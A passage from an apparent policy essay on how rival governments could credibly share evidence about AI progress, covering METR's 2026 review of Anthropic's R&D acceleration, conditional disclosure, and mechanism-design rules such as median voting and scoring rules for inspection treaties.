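Unravelling can stop early if publishing harms the state in other ways. Suppose the results would also reveal research methods, which hurts the state as much as a 25-point rise in the rival's estimate. A state at 10 percent still publishes, but one at 60 percent does not, because publishing could lower the rival's estimate by at most 20 points. The rival then treats every silent state as if it were at 70 percent, which misjudges both the state at 60 and the one at 80 by 10 points. If revealing the methods hurt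 as much as a rise of more than 60 points, no state would publish.

The rival may also be unsure whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has no results, and a state without results cannot prove it. If only states at 10 percent publish, silence implies an estimate of 58 percent. A state at 60 percent then prefers to stay silent, and a state at 80 percent can hide among states with no results. Unravelling resumes only when the rival thinks it more than 60 percent likely that the state has results. A government can preserve this doubt by not running experiments that might produce awkward results.

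The most serious problem for talks about AI is that states may want to mislead in either direction. Suppose the rival is sure the results exist, but thinks the state is equally likely to want light inspections or strict ones. States that want light inspections publish only a result of 10 percent, and those that want strict ones publish only a result of 60 or 80 percent. The results of silent states then include all three values and average 50 percent, so the rival learns nothing about the results from silence. A single state may also have both motives, because evidence of rapid progress could provoke an attack and evidence of slow progress could reveal weakness.

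### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has tried a limited form of verifiable disclosure. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company instead gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

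One of these evaluators is METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it kept a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR neither requested nor received access to those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

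Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main statistical evidence was an index that combines many test scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

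Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

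The earlier example had the same problem, since the best evidence of fast progress may show others how to achieve it. But METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that more evidence existed, so Anthropic could not use the common excuse that it had nothing more to disclose.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. That is plausible, since METR relied most on the redacted evidence. But the redactions alone do not show it, because a company would want to hide its methods and bottlenecks even if progress were ordinary.

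### What the company had said before

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

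METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence.

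The August wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. Governments could mislead about AI in the same way, by reporting only that a figure is above or below a round number when that suits them. METR could correct the impression because it had seen both the private and public reports.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where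 research is heading.

An earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so disclosure may not have forced the admission, despite the timing. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. A government that misstates its beliefs to a rival faces no such penalty.

### A friendly evaluator

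Anthropic invited METR in, and METR does not build competing models. METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised Anthropic anyway, which makes its conclusions more believable, but it still depends on companies' goodwill for access.

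Inspectors from a rival government would be much less welcome. Through them, that government could obtain and use the measures of algorithmic progress that Anthropic would not show its competitors. The two sides could appoint a neutral evaluator, but China might not trust an American nonprofit, and the United States would probably object to a Chinese one.

The host, Anthropic, also had a lot of control. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. A rival would wonder what the check would have shown, though a friendly reader might assume it was too much trouble.

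### What outsiders had misjudged

The disclosures of late 2026 show how far outside estimates can be from what insiders know. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to defend. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

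Public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have also typically been too high, according to its chief science officer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rival that relied on the public estimates would have attributed too much of Anthropic's progress to its chips and too little to its methods.

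This matters for agreements that limit or monitor compute, such as the cap on training that Scher and colleagues propose. If a strong model needs less compute than outsiders think, inspectors have to look for smaller hidden data centres. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls Kaplan's figure bad news for such agreements, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply notes that the figure covers most of the released models, but not all, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. The worry is still reasonable because better algorithms would make any fixed cap less effective over time.

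### What shared measurements leave open

Two governments could accept all of these measurements and still disagree about takeoff. METR's team saw the redacted material and still was not unanimous about the main estimate. METR says that much of the material had several plausible interpretations.

Some disagreements come from the choice of measure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new training methods help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. Two analysts with the same records could therefore report very different rates of progress if they measured at different scales. Davidson asks companies to publish data that would help settle how much this matters for a rapid takeoff.

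Data on whether a lead would be decisive are harder to find, because that also depends on what a state could do with better AI and how its rivals would respond. Two governments might again put the probability that a lead would be decisive at 80 and 20 percent. If both accept that research has doubled in speed, and think this is one and a half times as likely if a lead would be decisive as if it would not, their estimates rise only to 86 and 27 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, the first government would want an 81 percent chance of detecting cheating, and the second a 61 percent chance.

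Shared measurements may still help governments decide how quickly inspectors must work. In Gan's example, a follower needed 12 months of secret research to catch up with a paused leader. If research went twice as fast, the follower would need only six, and both governments could accept that figure without agreeing on what would happen next. But METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would put the inspectors' deadline between four and nine months. Each state would choose the deadline that supported the inspections it wanted, with a shorter one justifying stricter inspections.

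### Disclosing only if the other side does

A government may be willing to show its evidence only if it sees its rival's in return. Suppose each of two states gains 10 from seeing the other's evidence and loses 6 from revealing its own. If both disclose, each gains 4. But whatever the other does, each state does better by withholding its evidence, because it avoids the loss of 6. Under conditional disclosure, the states reveal their evidence together or not at all. Each then chooses between gaining 4 and gaining nothing, so both agree to disclose.

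Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), using computer agents that can make binding commitments that depend on one another's commitments, including commitments to reveal private information. They prove that under certain conditions these agents can reach an efficient outcome (one where no alternative is better for everyone) without a mediator. Governments cannot bind themselves as reliably, so they would probably need a neutral party to hold both sides' evidence and release it at the same time.

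The AI companies have recently exchanged evidence without any such arrangement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's record the following month. OpenAI went first with no guarantee of a reply, which suggests it did not expect to lose much by publishing. Neither company revealed how it had achieved its results.

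Loss is also imperfect evidence. It leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could also game it. For example, a very capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely, though it would presumably predict ordinary text badly. A state that wanted to appear less advanced than it is could train its models in a similar way, so its rival would have to check how it produced its loss figures.

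Conditional disclosure does not help a state that would lose more by revealing its evidence than it would gain from the exchange. If one state's loss from disclosure were 13 rather than 6, the exchange would leave it 3 worse off, and it would refuse even if it had told the truth about AI. Its rival might wrongly take the refusal as proof of bad faith.

Revealing less could make the exchange acceptable. If a neutral evaluator's summary harmed that state by only 4 and still benefited each side by 7, the state would gain 3. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something similar for companies. They would regularly publish how they divide their compute between uses such as research and serving customers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. This could show a rival how heavily a laboratory was investing in more capable models without revealing how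 to build them.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker. In one game, two players each choose one of two places to search for treasure, and split it if both find it. A defender who alone knows the right place expects three-quarters of the treasure, but if both know, each expects half, which is no better than if neither did. In another game, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. The parallel is loose because the model is not about treaties, but it supports looking for evidence that reassures a rival without strengthening it.

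Rival states have made reciprocal disclosures before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site as part of joint work on verifying limits on nuclear tests. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights but limited what they could reveal. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verifying AI agreements may be a suitable area for rivals to cooperate.

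Both arrangements dealt with things the two sides could define in advance, such as the size of an explosion or the resolution of a camera. Two governments exchanging evidence about AI would have to agree on which laboratories and which measurements to include. A state with a secret programme could then hand over accurate records from its declared laboratories and leave out the secret programme.

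## Can negotiating rules make honest reporting pay?

Governments that cannot judge each other's claims could agree on an incentive-compatible rule, a procedure under which each party does best by reporting truthfully. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972, according to Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), and others have since used it to study auctions, taxes and voting. Applying their results to AI inspections is an inference, and the inspection figures below are invented.

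### The revelation principle

Negotiators can make alternating offers, submit sealed bids or talk through a go-between. The revelation principle allows theorists to study all these procedures at once. Suppose two governments bargain by any of them, and each uses the strategy that is best for it given the other's. They could instead tell a referee their private information and let the referee carry out the same strategies for them. Neither would gain by lying, because the referee would then use the strategy meant for a government with different private information. So a simple procedure with honest reports can produce the same outcome as a complicated one.

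The principle is most useful for showing what negotiators cannot achieve. If no rule that rewards honesty can produce a certain outcome, no other procedure can produce it either. The principle does not imply that honest reporting always leads to a good result.

The Nobel Prize page gives the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other, but each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both name a price and split the difference, Erika has reason to ask for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter has reason to offer less than it is worth to him. At best, they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika, and no voluntary procedure does better on average. They complete about 56 percent of the sales that would benefit both. Because the sales they miss are the least valuable, they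 still get about 84 percent of the possible gains.

A government that offered to pay its rival to accept stricter inspections would face the same difficulty. The rival would exaggerate what inspections would expose, and the government would understate how much it wanted them. Some deals that would benefit both sides would fail, however well the two governments designed the talks.

The referee must also keep its promises about how it will use the reports. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, consider a referee that cannot fully commit to an outcome. If only one party has private information, honesty can still be one of its best strategies, but it may sometimes lie. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that without commitment the revelation principle breaks down when more than one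 party has private information, as rival governments do. A government that learns its rival is terrified of a decisive lead cannot credibly promise to ignore this in the next round of talks.

### Averages and medians

In the earlier example, state A's ideal chance of detection was 0.8 and state B's was 0.4, because B had more secrets to protect. Suppose each state demands a chance of detection between 0 and 1, and a treaty sets the standard at the average. Honest demands would give 0.6, but A could raise the standard by demanding more and B could lower it by demanding less. A ends up demanding 1 and B ends up demanding 0, which gives 0.5.

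The demands then reveal only which side of 0.5 each state's ideal is on. A would demand 1 whether its ideal was 0.6 or 0.9. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows that most voters go to the extremes when an average decides the result. With two equal voters, the outcome is the median of 0.5 and their two ideals. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) extends this finding to a wider family of averages.

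Limiting the demands does not solve the problem. If both demands had to be between 0.4 and 1, A would demand 1, B would demand 0.4, and the standard would be 0.7. The states would argue about the limits instead.

A better rule takes the median, or middle value, of the two demands and a default of 0.6 that the states fix beforehand.

| A's demand | B's demand | Standard under the average | Standard under the median |
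|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.4 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 (honest) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Under the median rule, A gains nothing by demanding more than 0.8. Demanding less than 0.6 would lower the standard, which A does not want. The same reasoning applies to B in reverse. Honesty is also the safest choice if a state has misjudged its rival. If B unexpectedly demanded 0.95, A would get its ideal of 0.8 if it had been honest, but 0.95 if it had demanded 1. Washington was similarly stuck with stricter inspections than it wanted when Moscow accepted its demand for chemical weapons inspections.

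*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) proved that such rules are the only ones that reward honesty, treat voters alike and never pick an outcome that all voters would want to change. The proof assumes that each voter has one favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. Each rule takes the median of the votes and a set of fixed ballots, with one fewer fixed ballot than voters. Two states therefore need only one fixed ballot, the default, and choosing a rule means choosing that default. A default of 0 always selects the lower demand, which lets either state veto stricter inspection, while a default of 1 always selects the higher.

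The states would need to fix the default before they knew which of them it would favour. Once they knew their ideals, A would argue for a default of 0.8 and B for 0.4. Moulin also thought the result would be difficult to extend to decisions about two things at once, but an inspection agreement has to settle the number of visits, the notice inspectors must give and which sites they can enter.

Even when the median rule works, it shows which standards the states prefer, not what they believe about AI. In this example, both believe a covert lead has a 30 percent chance of being decisive, and A truthfully asks for an 80 percent chance of detection only because inspections do it little harm. The resulting standard may also be too weak to deter cheating. Deterrence requires a 63 percent chance of detection here, so at 60 percent either state would gain about 1.4 by cheating. A default of 63 percent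 would fix this, but to choose it the states would have to agree on how likely a covert lead is to be decisive.

### A choice of treaties

A government can also offer its rival a choice of treaties and learn from which one it picks. Suppose a looser treaty gives each side a 40 percent chance of detecting cheating, and a stricter one gives each side an 80 percent chance and pays the rival 5 units. With the payoffs used earlier, moving from 40 to 80 percent makes A better off by 4 and B worse off by 8. A rival like A would therefore pick the stricter treaty, and a rival like B would pick the looser one despite the payment. The choice is more informative than a statement because B would lose 3 by pretending to be like A.

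But A and B have the same belief about AI, so this choice reveals only their exposure costs. Belief can also affect the choice, since a government that fears a decisive lead should value detection more. In the earlier formula, both states valued detecting cheating with certainty at 40, before exposure costs. Suppose a more alarmed state values it at 70 but has as many secrets as B. Moving to the stricter treaty is then worth 4 to this state, the same as to A. No payment can separate this alarmed state with many secrets from A, a relaxed state with few, because both would always make the same choice.

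A further offer could distinguish A from the alarmed state. The government could give up 12 units to provide neutral inspectors who report only whether the rival complies, which would halve the government's losses from exposure. Under the stricter treaty, this would save A 8 units and the alarmed state 16, so only the alarmed state would accept. But if it thought its rival would exploit evidence of its fear, it might hide that fear by declining the offer, forgoing a net gain of 4 units.

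In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study menus of licences designed to attract only AI companies that follow the rules. A company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence. The licence limits what the company can charge, depending on its test results. Suppose the fee is 10 and a licence earns 15 if the company passes a test and nothing if it fails. A compliant company that passes 90 percent of the time expects to earn 13.5, so it enters. A non-compliant company that passes half the time expects to earn 7.5, so it stays out.

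Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can work perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours is also non-compliant. A list of separate requirements often fails this condition. Suppose a company must average at least 60 on each of two tests, and it has one model that scores 90 and 40 and another that scores 40 and 90. Each model fails one test, but the company can average 65 on both by switching between them at random. A state might get around a treaty with several limits in the same way if inspectors judged compliance by averages.

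Licences would also give a regulator less power over a state than over a company. A licence can limit everything a company earns from its product, whereas a state that cheats gets its reward from the AI itself. In the earlier example, undetected cheating was worth 33.5 on average, so losing a licence worth 15 would not deter it.

### Scoring a forecast

Governments could instead report the probability that a covert lead would be decisive and accept a penalty for a poor forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters most, on average, for giving the probability they believe. A common version treats an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then penalises the squared difference between that number and the forecast.

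A forecaster who thinks an event is 30 percent likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², which is 0.21. If the same forecaster says 50 percent, the expected penalty is 0.25. In general, a forecast that differs from the real belief by d adds d² to the expected penalty.

The rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares only about the score. A government also cares about how its forecast affects the inspections. Suppose it gains 10 for each full unit by which it misstates its belief, and the penalty is 50 times the squared error. Misstating its belief by d then gains it 10d and adds 50d² to its expected penalty. The government does best by misstating its belief by 0.1, which gains it 1 and adds 0.5 to the expected penalty. Reducing the misstatement to 0.01 would take a penalty ten times as large. The assumed gain of 10 per unit is close to the gain in the inspection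 example, where B gained 2.6 by claiming a belief 0.21 below its real one, or about 12 per unit.

A lie of predictable size does little harm because the rival can correct for it. If the rival knows the government gains 10 per unit, it can subtract 0.1 from the government's forecast. In cheap talk, a speaker responds to a listener's scepticism by exaggerating more, but here the growing penalty would outweigh the gain. The correction fails near 0 or 100 percent, where the government has no room to exaggerate further, or if the rival does not know whether the government wants to overstate or understate.

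### Collecting from the winner

A scoring rule can only score a reported belief once the outcome is known. If no state gains a covert lead, nobody finds out whether such a lead would have been decisive, and if a state does gain a decisive advantage, nobody can enforce a penalty against it.

The economist Bryan Caplan has partly solved a similar problem in bets about the end of the world by having the optimist pay first and the pessimist repay more if the world survives. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes his payment of $250 to Greg Colburn, in return for $500 adjusted for inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan made the original bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy the world.

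The bet is weaker evidence of the pessimist's belief than it seems. If interest did not matter, Colburn would profit on average only if the world had more than a 50 percent chance of ending. But someone who would otherwise have to borrow for four years at 15 percent above inflation would profit on average even if the chance was only about 13 percent. Readers commenting on Econlib (2017) noted that the earlier bet also depended on whether anyone would remember to settle it, and that attitudes to risk made the bettors' beliefs hard to infer.

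Governments could make a similar bet. A government that calls AI ordinary could pay a rival that calls it decisive, and the rival would repay double in 2035 if no state had gained a decisive advantage by then. Repayment would be due only if no state was dominant, so nobody would have to collect from a dominant state. But the rival could spend the money on its AI programme, and it might refuse to repay. Leaving the money with a neutral country would prevent both, but the rival would then have no reason to bet, because it wants to use the money before takeoff.

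The alternative is to bet on earlier events that would make a decisive lead seem more or less likely. The forum post *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests research funding, debates in legislatures and the price of computing power. Researchers have also looked for such events systematically. *Conditional trees* describes how interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled forecasters produced 75 questions with checkable answers. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI spent eight weeks looking for events, mostly before 2030, that would most change their minds. At the start, the typical sceptic put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the typical worried participant at 25 percent. These projects were about catastrophe, so governments would need different questions to learn about national leads.

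A government may be able to decide the answers to some of these questions. Suppose it must forecast whether one of its laboratories will release a certain kind of model by the end of the year, and the penalty is 50 times the squared error. If it believes the chance is 30 percent and says so, its expected penalty is 10.5. It could instead forecast 100 percent, order the release and avoid any penalty, which would be worthwhile if the order cost it less than 10.5. Its forecast would then reflect its control over the release rather than its original estimate.

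In the comments on *Bets on an Extreme Future*, one reader warns that gamblers already bribe referees and hurt competitors, while another replies that financial markets survive a lot of corruption. Governments are a harder case because they have far more power over the events they would bet on. They have less control over the world price of computing, but that price is also much weaker evidence of whether a lead would be decisive.

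### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Rules may also fail to keep talks from breaking down, depending on what the parties are hiding. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle to study every procedure by which two states might avoid war, including mediation and arbitration. They require agreements to be voluntary, so a state can always reject a settlement and fight.

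In one case, both states know who would probably win a war but not how costly the other would find it. Suppose one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. An arbitrator can offer that state 60 and the other 40. Each would win the same amount on average by fighting, but would also bear the costs of war, so both accept the offer regardless of how high or low their costs are.

This works because the arbitrator ignores what the states say about their costs of fighting, which they would misstate for the reason Fearon gives. Fey and Ramsay prove that when these costs could be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war must give a state the same average settlement whatever its costs. So a state can gain from being more willing to fight only if there is some risk of war.

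Peace is harder to guarantee when states know each other's costs but not each other's strength. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak, but only it knows which. Evenly matched states each win a war half the time, and a strong state beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, so a strong state expects to win 65 percent of the time. If war costs each side 10, a strong state will not settle for less than 55 on average. Weak states can pretend to be strong, so a procedure that always avoids war must offer them at least 55 too. The two states would then need at least 110 between them, which is more than the prize is worth.

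Therefore, no voluntary procedure can eliminate the risk of war in this example. If war cost each side at least 15, both sides would always accept an even split. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when uncertainty is about strength and the costs of war are low enough, every voluntary procedure carries some risk of war.

### Which case is closer to AI?

A government's exposure cost resembles a hidden cost of war. It affects what that government will accept, but a rival that learned of it would not change its view of AI. Secret evidence about takeoff is more like hidden strength. If B's experiments suggest that a covert lead would be decisive, A has more to gain from getting one and more to fear from B getting one. A would change its plans if it saw the results, just as a state would reconsider a war if it learned that its enemy was strong.

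Some differences in belief come from starting assumptions rather than evidence, and these are closer to hidden costs. If A learned that B compares AI with electricity, A would have a better idea of how B will behave, but no new reason to think AI is like electricity. Beliefs about decisiveness seem closer to hidden strength when they rest on secret research, which is also when a rival has the most reason to want to know them.

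This is only an analogy, since failed talks about AI may lead to a race or more talks rather than war. Evidence of strength also helps one side at the other's expense, whereas evidence that leads in AI are decisive raises the stakes for both sides and may frighten them as much as it tempts them.

If the analogy holds, a race that both governments expect to survive corresponds to a war that does little damage, and talks would always carry some risk of failure. Fear of losing control makes governments expect more harm from a race, which could make an agreement possible even if they remained uncertain about each other's evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also separates the winner's advantage from the harm of uncontrolled superintelligence, and calculates how great that harm must be for states to prefer a pause.

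Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect of danger in a model of two AI companies. A disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. Both companies know how dangerous AI is, so the model does not cover governments that hide their beliefs about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

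### What mediators and outside money would need

Fey and Ramsay's result about hidden strength still applies when a mediator only carries messages or proposes terms. If each side is instead hiding how much it would be harmed by exposing its secrets, a mediator might do better by proposing a standard based on public information, such as how long a secret data centre would take to build. The mediator would have to ignore both sides' complaints about their secrets, and each side would still have to accept the standard.

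A mediator could also run the median rule privately. The governments would submit sealed demands, and the mediator would announce only the resulting standard. If the standard was 0.6, A would learn that B had demanded 0.6 or less, but not how much less. Both governments would need to trust the mediator to keep the demands secret and apply the rule correctly.

Some mediators might help without knowing any secrets. When the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model is intermediate, each company holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race. If governments were in that position, a mediator might only need to persuade each that the other expected restraint. Both would have to find the mediator credible, and each would need some way to see whether the other was keeping to the plan.

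An outside subsidy can prevent war when talk alone cannot. In the example with hidden strength, a third party could do this by adding 10 to the prize, enough to give each side 55. But the subsidy may have to be far larger. Suppose that only one state in ten is strong, strong states always beat weak ones, and war costs nothing. A strong state then expects to win 95 percent of the time, and guaranteeing peace takes a subsidy of 90 on a prize of 100.

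Fey and Ramsay suggest that an international organisation or a superpower might subsidise an agreement. No larger power exists to do this for the United States and China, although a group of other countries could contribute. Timing would also be a problem, because a government that expected to dominate the world soon would care little about money promised for later and could use money paid at once to race.

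Outside money might do more good if it paid for inspection methods that reveal less. In the example of states A and B, halving B's exposure cost would raise its ideal chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8, the same as A's. Neither would then have a reason to misstate its belief to get a different standard, though a state that planned to cheat would still want weaker inspections.
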